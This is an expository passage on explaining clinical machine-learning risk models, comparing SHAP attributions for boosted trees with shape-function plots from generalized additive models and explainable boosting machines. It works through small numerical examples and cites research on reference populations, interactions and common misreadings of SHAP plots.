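# SHAP attributions and shape-function plots as explanations of clinical machine-learning models

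## How SHAP values and shape functions describe a clinical risk model

A clinical risk model estimates a patient's probability of an outcome such as death in hospital, kidney failure within four years or a fall on the ward. It uses tabular data, with one row per patient and one column per predictor, such as age, blood pressure or creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function). Developers fit the model to past patients whose outcomes they know, then run it on new ones.

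A clinical risk model outputs a number, and clinicians usually want to know what lies behind it. One common way to explain the number is to compute SHAP values for the finished model. Each SHAP value belongs to one predictor and one patient, and a patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. The other common way is to build the model from shape functions, each of which is a curve that can be plotted and that converts one predictor's value into points on the risk score. SHAP is popular in clinical papers. For example, *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Falls*, a study of hospitalised older adults, pairs a boosted-tree model with SHAP values for the whole group and for single patients, so that ward staff could see a patient's risk and its main factors at the same time.

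### Why boosted trees count as black boxes

A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about a patient (is systolic pressure above 140? is age above 65?) that ends in a number. Boosting fits many small trees one after another, each to the error left by the earlier ones, and adds their outputs to get the prediction.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, modelled the risk of death over twenty years for 14,407 Americans, using 79 predictors. Their boosted model summed the outputs of 6,765 trees, each up to four questions deep, so a full record of how it reached one person's score could contain about 27,000 answers. None of that record is secret, but it is too long for anyone to take in. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human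 to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps proprietary. A boosted model with public code is a black box only in the first sense.

People accept this because boosted trees predict well. They beat linear models and neural networks on all three medical datasets that Lundberg and colleagues tested. Their lead over neural networks has since narrowed. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that boosted trees were still strong, but deep learning matched them given enough computing time, and pretrained "foundation models" did better on small datasets. Boosted trees may have more of an advantage on intensive-care records. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the boosted-tree package XGBoost clearly outperformed the foundation model TabPFNv2 on the intensive-care databases MIMIC and eICU. It trailed on diabetes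 and heart-disease data, though by less than the reported spread.

### Additive models and their curves

A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives up some of that freedom. Its formula is

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $E[y]$ is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of "yes". The sum runs over the $M$ predictors, where $x_j$ is the patient's value on predictor $j$ and $f_j$ is that predictor's shape function. The intercept $\beta_0$ is a constant. The link function $g$ is fixed and converts the prediction to a scale on which contributions can be added. A model with pair terms also includes functions $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for selected pairs of predictors, which let the effect of one depend on the value of the other.

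Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s, and early versions mostly used smooth curves called splines. In 2012 and 2013, Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and their co-workers replaced the splines with small decision trees and added terms for pairs of variables. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released InterpretML, the standard software for these models, which are called explainable boosting machines (EBMs).

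An EBM is also a long sum of trees, but each tree in the main part of the model can split on only one predictor. Training cycles through the predictors, taking a very small step on each so that their order does not matter. After training, the trees that split on age add up to a single function of age, which the software stores as a lookup table. The XGBoost sum cannot be reduced to curves in this way because one tree can split on age and then on creatinine.

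Caruana's (2020) tutorial slides describe adding pair terms by fitting the single-feature curves, freezing them, ranking all possible pairs by how well they fit the residuals, and then fitting as many of the top pairs as the user requests. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, the default since February 2024 adds greedy steps and smoothing to the round-robin scheme, and the curves may differ from those from older versions. Two hospitals that train EBMs on identical records with different versions could therefore publish somewhat different plots.

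Researchers disagree about how readable the pair terms are. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, argue that pair terms do not make a model less interpretable, because each one can be plotted as a heatmap. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, counters that the heatmaps EBMs produce in practice have such irregular contours and sharp local jumps that a practitioner cannot check them against medical knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a simple bump shape. On six benchmarks, its accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary GAMs and approached but did not match that of GAMs with free-form pair terms.

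### A small model, and the log-odds scale

For yes-or-no outcomes, the link function is nearly always the log-odds. If $p$ is the probability of death, the odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and negative log-odds mean a lower one. Because log-odds can take any value, a model can add any number of terms and the sum will still convert to a probability between 0 and 1.

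A model with two predictors is enough to show how this works:

log-odds of death = −3 + age term + creatinine term

The age term is 0 for patients under 60, 0.9 for those aged 60 to 79, and 1.6 for those 80 or older. The creatinine term is 0 if creatinine is normal and 1.2 if it is raised. Half of the patients are under 60, 30% are 60 to 79, and 20% are older. A quarter have raised creatinine. The model can give only six different predictions.

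| Age | Creatinine | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | Normal | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| 60 to 79 | Normal | −2.1 | 10.9% |
| 80 and over | Normal | −1.4 | 19.8% |
| Under 60 | Raised | −1.8 | 14.2% |
| 60 to 79 | Raised | −0.9 | 28.9% |
| 80 and over | Raised | −0.2 | 45.0% |

Raised creatinine adds 1.2 to the log-odds in every age group, which multiplies the odds by about 3.3. In probability, it adds about 9 percentage points for a patient under 60 and about 25 for a patient over 80. The conversion from log-odds to probability is steep near 50% and flat near 0% and 100%, so a step of 1.2 that starts near 0% moves the probability less than one that starts closer to 50%. A clinician who reads "creatinine: +1.2" as a fixed amount of extra risk will be wrong for most patients.

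Converting the average log-odds to a probability does not generally give the average predicted probability. The age term averages 0.59 across these patients (0.3 × 0.9 plus 0.2 × 1.6) and the creatinine term averages 0.30, so the average log-odds are −2.11, which convert to a probability of 10.8%. But if age and creatinine are unrelated, the average predicted probability is 13.4%.

### SHAP values

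SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the payout, and a player who never adds anything must get nothing. *Practical guide to SHAP analysis* (Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with three imaginary drugs that together produce a 90% response rate. Drug A achieves 40% alone, but adds only 5 points to Drug C and 10 to Drugs B and C combined. The rule averages each drug's contribution over every order in which the drugs could be added, which gives A 20.8 points, B 33.3 and C 35.8.

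Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put predictors in the place of the players and one patient's prediction in the place of the payout. Others had used Shapley's rule on models before, but their paper and its software made the method popular. The formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

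$\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of predictor $i$ for this patient. $N$ is the set of all predictors, and $M$ is the number of predictors. $S$ runs over every group of predictors that excludes $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is the size of the group. The term $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the patient's values on the predictors in $S$ are known, so the bracket is the change in that average when the value of predictor $i$ also becomes known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the predictors in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Computing $v(S)$ requires a rule for filling in the unknown predictors, and the two main versions of SHAP, interventional and observational, use different rules.

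*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a toy model that gives a risk score of 80 to people with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, revealing the fever first raises the expected score from 20 to 40, the average among people with fever, so fever gets 20 points. Revealing the cough then raises the score from 40 to 80, so cough gets 40. If cough is revealed first, the amounts swap. SHAP averages the two orders, so each symptom gets 30 points. The paper also reports a study in which 34 online participants saw this model and divided the 60 points between the symptoms. An even split was the most common answer. This is mild support for SHAP's answer at best, because fever and cough play identical parts in the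 model.

For any model, a patient's SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, as in the toy case, where 20 + 30 + 30 = 80. Every SHAP plot depends on this property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that, once the rule for unknown predictors is fixed, Shapley's formula is the only additive attribution that has local accuracy, gives a missing predictor zero, and never lowers a predictor's attribution when the model changes to give that predictor more effect.

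SHAP values always depend on the group of patients used for comparison. The same model can give a 70-year-old's age a positive SHAP value when compared with the general public and a negative one when compared with patients on a geriatric ward.

Calculating SHAP values directly from the formula takes a lot of computation, because 79 predictors form about 6 × 10²³ groups. Lundberg, Erion and Lee found a faster method that uses the structure of trees to calculate the exact values. It explained one prediction from a model with 1,000 deep trees and 100 predictors in 0.08 seconds. SHAP has commonly been used with boosted trees since then.

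### What each plot answers

Four plots do most of the work in clinical papers, and each suits a different question.

| Plot | Covers | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | One patient, all predictors | Why is this patient's prediction above or below average? |
| Summary (beeswarm) | All patients, all predictors | Which predictors move predictions most, and in which direction? |
| Dependence | All patients, one predictor | How does the contribution vary with the predictor's value, and among patients who share that value? |
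| Shape | The model, one predictor | What does the model add to the score at each value? |

A waterfall plot starts at the average prediction and moves to the patient's prediction, with one arrow per predictor. Red arrows raise the prediction and blue arrows lower it. For an 82-year-old with raised creatinine in the two-predictor model, the plot would start at −2.11 and end at −0.2, and the arrows for age and creatinine would add up to the difference of 1.91.

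A summary plot shows every patient's SHAP values for each predictor. Each predictor has a row, and each patient is a dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour runs from blue for a low predictor value to red for a high one. Lundberg, Erion and Lee drew one for 9,932 people from a US health survey. In the row for systolic blood pressure, most dots were near zero and a long tail extended to the right, because the reading made a large difference to the predictions for a minority of people with high pressure. A bar chart of average SHAP values would have shown only a middling bar for blood pressure, hiding the tail. Bar charts also omit the direction of the effect. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues report that age moved their blood-pressure predictions by 5.86 mm Hg on average, but that average doesn't show whether older or younger people had higher predictions.

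A dependence plot shows a single predictor, with its value on the horizontal axis, its SHAP value on the vertical axis, and a dot for each patient. Patients with the same predictor value often have different SHAP values, and this vertical spread indicates an interaction with other predictors. In the twenty-year mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, a systolic pressure of 180 raised the scores of younger people more than those of older people, so the dots at 180 spread out vertically.

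A shape plot has a single line with no spread because the curve is part of the model and depends only on its own predictor. Chen and colleagues show the curve for the P/F ratio, a measure of blood oxygenation, from an EBM that predicts death in intensive care. The contribution to risk is high at low ratios and falls towards 1,000. Beneath the curve, they show how many patients have each value. This is useful because a curve continues across ranges with hardly any patients, where a dependence plot would have few dots. The height of a curve also depends on a convention. Adding 0.5 to a curve and subtracting 0.5 from the intercept changes no prediction, so software usually shifts each curve to average zero over the patients. After this shift, the interventional SHAP values of a GAM without interactions equal the heights of its curves, as Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) show in *From Shapley Values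 to Generalized Additive Models and back*.

Shape functions can also explain the prediction for a single patient. The reader finds the patient's value on each curve, reads off the height there, and sorts the heights by size.

The scale on the axis matters for all four plots. Shape plots for yes-or-no outcomes are normally in log-odds, but SHAP software can work in log-odds or in probability. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues calculated SHAP values on both scales for a breast-cancer model. The same predictor ranked first each time, with an average SHAP value of 0.26 in probability and 3.81 in log-odds. On either scale, SHAP values describe the model. A high value for creatinine means that the model's output depends heavily on creatinine, but it does not show that lowering a patient's creatinine would help.

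### Rudin's case for glass-box models

Rudin argues that in high-stakes settings, including medicine, developers should build models that people can read directly instead of explaining black boxes. One reason, according to Rudin, is that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful predictors, where simple and complex methods often perform about the same. In a project on power-grid failures in New York, Rudin's team found at most a 1% difference between algorithms. Reading the model and then fixing the data brought larger gains.

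The early EBM results fit this. On a heart-disease dataset, Nori and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.916 for their EBM and 0.870 for XGBoost. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. On breast-cancer data, all five models they compared, including logistic regression, scored between 0.992 and 0.995. The developers ran these tests themselves at default settings, and the heart dataset has 303 patients, so the results show only that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability can be absent. Rudin accepts that some field may need a black box but says she has not encountered one.

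Rudin also argues that no explanation can be completely faithful to a black box, because one that matched it everywhere would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for 10% of cases. This objection does not fit SHAP well, because SHAP values add up to the model's output for every patient. Rudin's further objection, that a correct explanation can leave out too much to be useful, applies much better. One number per predictor does not tell a clinician what the score would be if the creatinine result were different.

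That gap matters when a clinician has information that is missing from the database, as Rudin also points out. Suppose the 82-year-old's raised creatinine was a laboratory mix-up and the true result is normal. In the two-predictor model, the doctor can subtract 1.2, and the risk drops from 45.0% to 19.8%. If the score came from 6,765 trees, subtracting creatinine's SHAP value would not in general give the corrected prediction, so the doctor would need to run the model again to be safe.

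Lundberg and colleagues counter that simple models can mislead as well. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. Once the true relationship was even moderately curved, a linear model put weight on irrelevant predictors, and boosted trees described the relationship more accurately. This is a weakness of linear models more than of GAMs, which can fit curves. A harder problem for GAMs is that people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two, as Rudin's own paper notes. A GAM built on all 79 predictors in the mortality data would be exact and open to inspection, but readers would have to study 79 curves as well as the heatmaps.

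## Mathematical results for models without interactions

A few lines of algebra show that, for a GAM with no pair terms, interventional SHAP values and shape functions give the same numbers. This equality depends on the scale of the score and on the patients used for comparison, but not on correlations between predictors.

### Why the numbers are equal

Write the model's score for a patient $x$, in log-odds, as $F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Interventional SHAP needs the average score $v(S)$ for every group $S$ of known predictors. To get it, the software keeps the patient's own values for the predictors in $S$, borrows the remaining values from a reference patient, and records the score. It does this for each of $n$ reference patients $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(n)}$ and averages the results. Because the score is a sum, its average is the sum of the averages of its parts:

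$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} \bar f_j, \qquad \bar f_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_j\big(z_j^{(k)}\big)$$

A known predictor contributes the patient's own height on its curve. An unknown one contributes $\bar f_j$, the average height among the reference patients. When the software reveals predictor $i$, that predictor's entry changes from $\bar f_i$ to $f_i(x_i)$ and every other entry stays the same:

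$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = f_i(x_i) - \bar f_i$$

The right-hand side does not contain $S$, so revealing predictor $i$ changes the score by the same amount whichever predictors came before it. Shapley's formula averages these changes over all orders, with weights that sum to 1, and the average of identical numbers is that number:

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \bar f_i$$

The SHAP value of predictor $i$ is the height of its shape function at the patient's value, minus the function's average over the reference patients, $\bar f_i$. This holds even when predictors are correlated, for example if creatinine rises steeply with age, because $\bar f_i$ depends only on the reference patients' values of predictor $i$.

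Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that if each term of a GAM involves at most $n$ predictors, Shapley-based explanations with terms for up to $n$ predictors recover the model's own functions. Ordinary SHAP values are the case $n = 1$. The theorem holds for interventional SHAP under any dependence between predictors, but for observational SHAP only if the predictors are independent. Observational SHAP fills in unknown values from patients similar to the one being explained, so learning the patient's age also changes the expected value of the creatinine term, and the cancellation above fails.

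They also checked the result with standard software. They trained an EBM without pair terms on census records to predict which Californians commute for more than 20 minutes, then ran Kernel SHAP, a method that estimates interventional SHAP values for any model, with its default settings. For the predictor that codes the area where a person works, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the shape-function curve, even though that curve jumps in steps. The small gaps are estimation error.

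The simplest additive model is linear, where $f_j(x_j) = w_j x_j$ and the formula becomes $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$. If each extra mm Hg of systolic pressure adds 0.02 to the log-odds, a patient at 160 in a population averaging 130 gets a SHAP value of 0.6 for blood pressure. Lundberg and Lee published this special case in 2017 for independent predictors, but interventional SHAP gives the same formula without assuming independence.

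### The two-predictor model worked through

In the example model from the previous section, age adds 0, 0.9 or 1.6 to the log-odds of death and raised creatinine adds 1.2. The average contributions are 0.59 for age and 0.30 for creatinine. For an 85-year-old with raised creatinine, the average score changes as follows.

| Known about the patient | Average log-odds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.11 |
| Age only | −1.10 |
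| Creatinine only | −1.21 |
| Both | −0.20 |

Age adds 1.01 to the score whether it is revealed first (from −2.11 to −1.10) or second (from −1.21 to −0.20), which is 1.6 − 0.59. Creatinine adds 0.90 in either order, which is 1.2 − 0.30. The baseline and the two SHAP values sum to −0.20, a risk of about 45%.

The same subtraction gives an age value of −0.59 for patients under 60, 0.31 for those aged 60 to 79, and 1.01 for those aged 80 or more. A 62-year-old with raised creatinine and a 78-year-old with a normal result therefore both get 0.31. In a dependence plot for age, every dot would lie on one of three flat steps, which together form the age curve after the usual shift to average zero.

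Now suppose that age and creatinine are strongly related, with raised creatinine in everyone over 80, one in six patients aged 60 to 79, and nobody younger. A quarter of the patients still have raised creatinine, and the age groups have not changed, so the averages are still 0.59 and 0.30, and no patient's SHAP values change.

Changing the scale breaks the equality. If age and creatinine are unrelated and the software computes SHAP values in probability, the 85-year-old with raised creatinine gets 16.5 percentage points for age, while another 85-year-old with normal creatinine gets 11.4. The model has not changed, but dots for people of the same age are now at different heights because the conversion from log-odds to probability is uneven, as described earlier. Readers who see vertical spread in a dependence plot should check the axis before concluding that the model contains an interaction.

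### Boosted trees that are additive in one predictor

The algebra above also holds for some models that are not fully additive. If a score is a function of age plus a function of the other predictors, the second function cancels when age is revealed, even if it contains interactions. The SHAP value for age is again the age function minus its average.

Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proved a version of this for TreeSHAP, the fast method for tree models. A developer can make a boosted model additive in a predictor by allowing trees that split on that predictor to split on nothing else. Trees that don't use the predictor give it a SHAP value of zero. Every other tree depends on that predictor alone, so the predictor's SHAP value is the tree's output minus a constant. Summing over the trees gives a SHAP dependence plot with the same shape as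 the predictor's partial dependence plot. The partial dependence plot shows the average prediction after setting the predictor to each value in turn for every patient, and for an additive predictor it matches the shape function up to a vertical shift. The proof covers both interventional TreeSHAP and the "path-dependent" variant, which uses patient counts stored in the trees instead of a separate reference group.

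Mayer illustrated the result with XGBoost on 82,017 synthetic workers' compensation claims. The first model allowed each tree a single split, so it was additive in all ten predictors, and the SHAP dots ran parallel to the partial dependence curves. In the plot for sex, being female raised the logarithm of the expected claim by 0.32, equivalent to raising the expected claim by about 38%, with everything else held fixed. The second model let eight predictors interact and kept only the date and sex additive. The SHAP dots for those two still formed clean curves, while those for the other predictors showed vertical scatter.

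A hospital could use the same constraint to keep the effect of a treatment readable in an otherwise flexible model. Mayer concludes that analysts can use either kind of plot for predictors constrained this way.

Most published clinical models have no such constraint, and their developers may not know how close to additive they are. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) propose training a GAM on the same data. If it easily matches the black box's accuracy or easily reproduces its predictions, they regard SHAP explanations of that dataset as generally trustworthy. Reproducing the predictions is a much better check, because two models can be equally accurate and still compute different functions. A GAM that is as accurate as XGBoost therefore does not prove that XGBoost has no interactions. A developer whose GAM does match could deploy the GAM instead.

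### What one patient's SHAP value leaves out

Mayer's conclusion applies to plots of many patients. Clinicians at the bedside more often see a waterfall plot for one patient, which gives the height of each curve at only one point.

In the example model, the waterfall plot for a 79-year-old with raised creatinine shows a modest +0.31 for age. The age curve shows the same 0.31, but also a jump of 0.70 at 80, which will raise this patient's predicted risk from 28.9% to 45.0% on their next birthday with no change in health. A clinician who sees the curve can recognise that the jump comes from the model's age bands and discount it, but the waterfall plot alone gives no reason to suspect it. Real EBMs also contain such steps, because the software sorts each predictor into bins and fits trees to them, which makes every curve a step function (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2026, *Explainable Boosting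 Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*).

SHAP values omit slopes and thresholds because of how they are defined mathematically. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that a SHAP value depends on the patient's own values and is unrelated to the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a value changes slightly. Two patients can have equal SHAP values for a feature even if a small change in it would barely affect one patient's score and sharply change the other's.

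SHAP values are also easy to misuse as answers to "what if" questions. In the laboratory mix-up from the previous section, the doctor subtracted the full 1.2 for raised creatinine and got the correct risk of 19.8%. Subtracting the SHAP value of 0.90 instead would give 25.0%. The SHAP value is smaller because it compares this patient with an average over patients, a quarter of whom have raised creatinine. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues more generally that Shapley values do not show people how to change a prediction, partly because they give no direction for the change. The software in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) offers SHAP to show how much each factor contributed and a separate counterfactual method to show what would change the outcome. A shape function shows both for an additive model, since the reader can find the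 other value on the curve and take the difference.

Readers can work out every patient's waterfall plot from the shape-function curves and the reference averages, but they cannot recover a curve from one waterfall plot.

### The reference population

The term $\bar f_i$ is an average over reference patients, so a SHAP value depends on which patients are used. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) shows that a SHAP value computed against a group is the average of the values computed against each of its members. For example, the 85-year-old's SHAP value of 1.01 for age is a weighted average. The 85-year-old's age term is 1.6 higher than that of the 50% of reference patients under 60, 0.7 higher than that of the 30% aged 60 to 79, and equal to that of the 20% in the same age band.

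Here is the same patient compared with three different reference groups.

| Reference group | Baseline | Age | Creatinine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients in the example | −2.11 | 1.01 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| A ward where everyone is over 80 and half have raised creatinine | −0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| One patient under 60 with normal creatinine | −3.00 | 1.60 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

Age is the main reason for the patient's predicted risk of 45% when the reference group is all patients, but it contributes nothing to the same prediction when the reference group is the ward. Both attributions are correct for their reference group, though a waterfall plot rarely names the group it uses.

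For a single predictor in an additive model, changing the reference group moves every dot in a dependence plot up or down by the same amount, so the plot keeps its shape. But this changes the value at which SHAP crosses zero and the predictor appears to turn from protective to harmful. Bernard, Doumard and colleagues (2023) give a clinical example in *Explainable machine learning framework to predict personalized physiological aging*. They trained XGBoost to estimate age from blood and urine tests in 60,322 participants in a US health survey, then computed SHAP values relative to people of the same age. For HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, SHAP crossed zero at 5.4% in young people and 5.8% in those over 50. They present such crossings as alert thresholds that adapt to age. But a crossing marks roughly the typical value for the comparison group, which may not be a healthy one. Their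 model is not additive, so interactions may also account for part of the shift.

Some researchers use healthy people as the reference instead. *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* compares each person with healthy people within about two years of their age, so the attributions describe how that person differs from healthy peers. That seems sensible for an ageing clock, but a model for triage in an emergency department would need a different reference.

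Choosing reference patients at random also adds noise. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) explained deep-learning models on MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database, with different random reference samples. The variance of the SHAP values for age, summed across patients, fell from 153 with 100 reference patients to 11 with 1,000. In an additive model, the only random part is $\bar f_i$, so everyone's value would be off by the same amount. In the two-predictor example, the age values would typically be off by about 0.12 with 30 random reference patients and about 0.02 with 1,000.

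Errors of that size can reorder predictors whose contributions are close. In a breast-radiotherapy application, *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* compared SHAP rankings computed from different random samples of 30 cases. The average rank correlation was 0.59, and two top-ten lists shared only about six predictors. That model was a set of rules and its SHAP values were estimates, so rankings from an additive model with exact values should be more stable.

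*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) varied the reference group for a mortality model. Raising the share of deaths in the group from 8.8% to 50% changed the ranking of predictors, although the most and least important stayed roughly the same. It also removed most of the dots that went against the general trend, such as one for age. If the model were additive and the SHAP values exact, a new reference group would move all of a predictor's dots by the same amount, so the stray dots must have come from interactions or estimation error.

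*RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training data and the full dataset as having a negligible effect if their distributions match. This is reasonable for two large samples of the same patients, but it does not help decide whether to compare an 85-year-old with the general public or with the ward, because those distributions differ by design.

### Range and uncertainty

An EBM's curve continues without limit in both directions, unlike the dots in a dependence plot. In the worked example in InterpretML's *EBM Internals*, the first of a continuous predictor's three bins runs from minus infinity to 7.5 and the last from 8.5 to plus infinity. A reader can therefore see how the model would treat a creatinine result higher than any in the training data before it is used on such a patient. But the line looks equally solid whether it is based on thousands of patients or none.

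According to InterpretML's *What the FAQ*, InterpretML by default trains eight smaller EBMs on random 85% subsamples of the data and draws error bars on the shape functions from their disagreement. On an income dataset, the error bars for age widen sharply above 70, where there are few people. Standard SHAP plots have no error bars, so a dot at age 88 looks as reliable as a dot at 50. For an additive model, both plots show the same quantity, so a developer could in principle put the shape function's error bars behind the SHAP dots.

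Eight subsamples give only a rough idea of the uncertainty, and proper confidence intervals have usually required refitting the model many times on resampled data. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, avoid the refitting by changing how the model trains, replacing the sum of trees with a moving average. This gives a confidence interval for each curve, using an amount of computation that does not grow with the number of patients. A hospital with an ordinary EBM would have to retrain it to get these intervals.

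## Mathematical results for models with interactions

When a model contains interactions, the amount that a predictor adds to the score depends on the patient's other values. SHAP still gives each predictor a single number per patient by dividing every interaction among the predictors involved. A plot of these numbers against the predictor's values can look like a shape function, but it does not show a fixed contribution for each value.

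### How SHAP divides an interaction

Suppose a score checks antibiotic prescribing using two yes/no predictors, infection and antibiotic. It equals 1 if an infected patient got the drug or an uninfected patient did not, and 0 otherwise. If half of the patients have an infection, half got the drug, and the two are independent, the average score is 0.5.

Learning that a patient has an infection does not change the expected score of 0.5, because the patient is still equally likely to have received the antibiotic or not. Learning whether the patient received it then changes the score to 1 or 0. The same happens in the other order, so the whole change of 0.5 goes to whichever predictor comes last. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each predictor half of the change.

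| Infection | Antibiotic | Score | SHAP, infection | SHAP, antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Changing the antibiotic to "no" for an infected patient who got the drug lowers the score by 1. The antibiotic's SHAP value drops from +0.25 to −0.25, which accounts for half of the change. The other half appears in the SHAP value for infection, although the infection has not changed. A plot of the average score against the antibiotic does not show the effect either. It is a flat line, because patients average 0.5 with or without the drug.

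Most interactions are less extreme, and the predictor also has some effect of its own. In the fever-and-cough model described earlier, which scores 80 for people with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, fever gets 30 points in a patient who also has a cough and 10 in a patient with fever alone. A dependence plot for fever would therefore have dots at two heights above "fever: yes".

Bordt and von Luxburg give the general rule. Any model can be written as a sum of single-predictor functions $f_i$, pair functions $f_{ij}$, functions of three predictors, and so on. The SHAP value of predictor $i$ is then

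$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

SHAP splits each interaction term evenly among the predictors in it. In the fever model, a patient with both symptoms has a single-predictor term of 20 for fever and a pair term of 20, so the SHAP value for fever is 20 + 10 = 30. For a patient with fever alone, the pair term is −20, so the value is 20 − 10 = 10.

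The formula explains the vertical scatter in dependence plots. The term $f_i$ is the same for all patients who share a value of predictor $i$, so it forms a curve. The interaction shares also depend on the patients' other values, so they move the dots above or below the curve. A single SHAP value does not separate these two parts, and it can be zero even for an important predictor. For example, if age has no effect alone, but its interaction with weight contributes +0.4 and its interaction with sex contributes −0.4, age receives half of each interaction and its SHAP value is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

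### From SHAP values to a full decomposition

The natural remedy is to report the interactions separately. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which extend SHAP by giving a number to every group of up to $n$ predictors. When $n$ equals the number of predictors, these values are the terms of the full sum, so no interaction is divided among predictors. In the prescribing example, setting $n = 2$ gives 0 to infection, 0 to the antibiotic, and +0.5 or −0.5 to the pair. For a treated, infected patient, the pair's number is calculated from averages as follows: 1 (both known) − 0.5 (infection known) − 0.5 (antibiotic known) + 0.5 (nothing known) = 0.5.

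They illustrate the effect on dependence plots with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a person's income group from the most similar people in the training data. In the ordinary SHAP plot for age, the dots scatter around a trend. The scatter shrinks as $n$ rises, and when $n$ reaches 10, the number of predictors, the dots form a single curve.

The full decomposition has too many terms to show a clinician, since ten predictors already produce 1,023. It is also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested their software on checkerboard functions, which extend the matching pattern to more predictors. They could estimate a three-way pattern precisely and reliably detect a seven-way pattern. However, estimating the seven-way pattern precisely would have taken prohibitively many samples, and estimates from small samples included lower-order effects that did not exist.

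The method is better used to find out how much interaction a model contains. Across four datasets, the nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than a GAM with no pair terms. So interactions in a model are not evidence that the outcome depends on them.

### Three ways to misread a SHAP plot

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, examine what a doctor would naturally conclude from SHAP values. They trained models on a public heart-disease dataset that merges records from several hospitals, with the outcome reduced to sick or healthy. The main model had 100 boosted trees, each at most three splits deep. In their example, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age.

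The doctor may first assume stability, meaning that similar patients of a similar age have similar SHAP values. This roughly holds in the boosted model, where most patients around 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1. It fails in a random forest (an average of many separately grown trees) trained on the same data with no depth limit. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, people of almost the same age had both positive and negative SHAP values for age.

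The other two misreadings come from the dependence plot, where the dots rise with age and a typical 53-year-old has a SHAP value of zero. The doctor may extrapolate and conclude that this 43-year-old would have a higher predicted risk if he were ten years older. Or the doctor may assume the model is monotonic in age and conclude that predicted risk rises with age for everyone.

Neither conclusion follows. For one patient, Günther and colleagues plotted the 50 nearest neighbours and again found that the SHAP value for age rose with age. But when they changed only that patient's age and reran the model, the predicted risk fell as age rose. The plot shows only the SHAP value for age, and changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of all the other predictors. For example, among the neighbours who had exercise-induced angina (chest pain on exertion), the SHAP value for angina ranged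 from 0.3 to 0.5, so it depended on other predictors, possibly including age. As in the prescribing example, part of one predictor's effect is attributed to another.

### From stable SHAP values to an additive model

The extrapolation that fails here would be correct in a model without interactions, where every dot lies on the curve. Günther and colleagues therefore ask how far a model is from additive within a limited region of similar patients, and they show that the vertical scatter gives an answer. Suppose that, for each of $d$ predictors, the variance of its SHAP value among patients who share the same value of that predictor is at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Then there is an additive model $g$ whose mean squared error in the region satisfies

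$$E\big[(f - g)^2\big] \le d^2 \varepsilon$$

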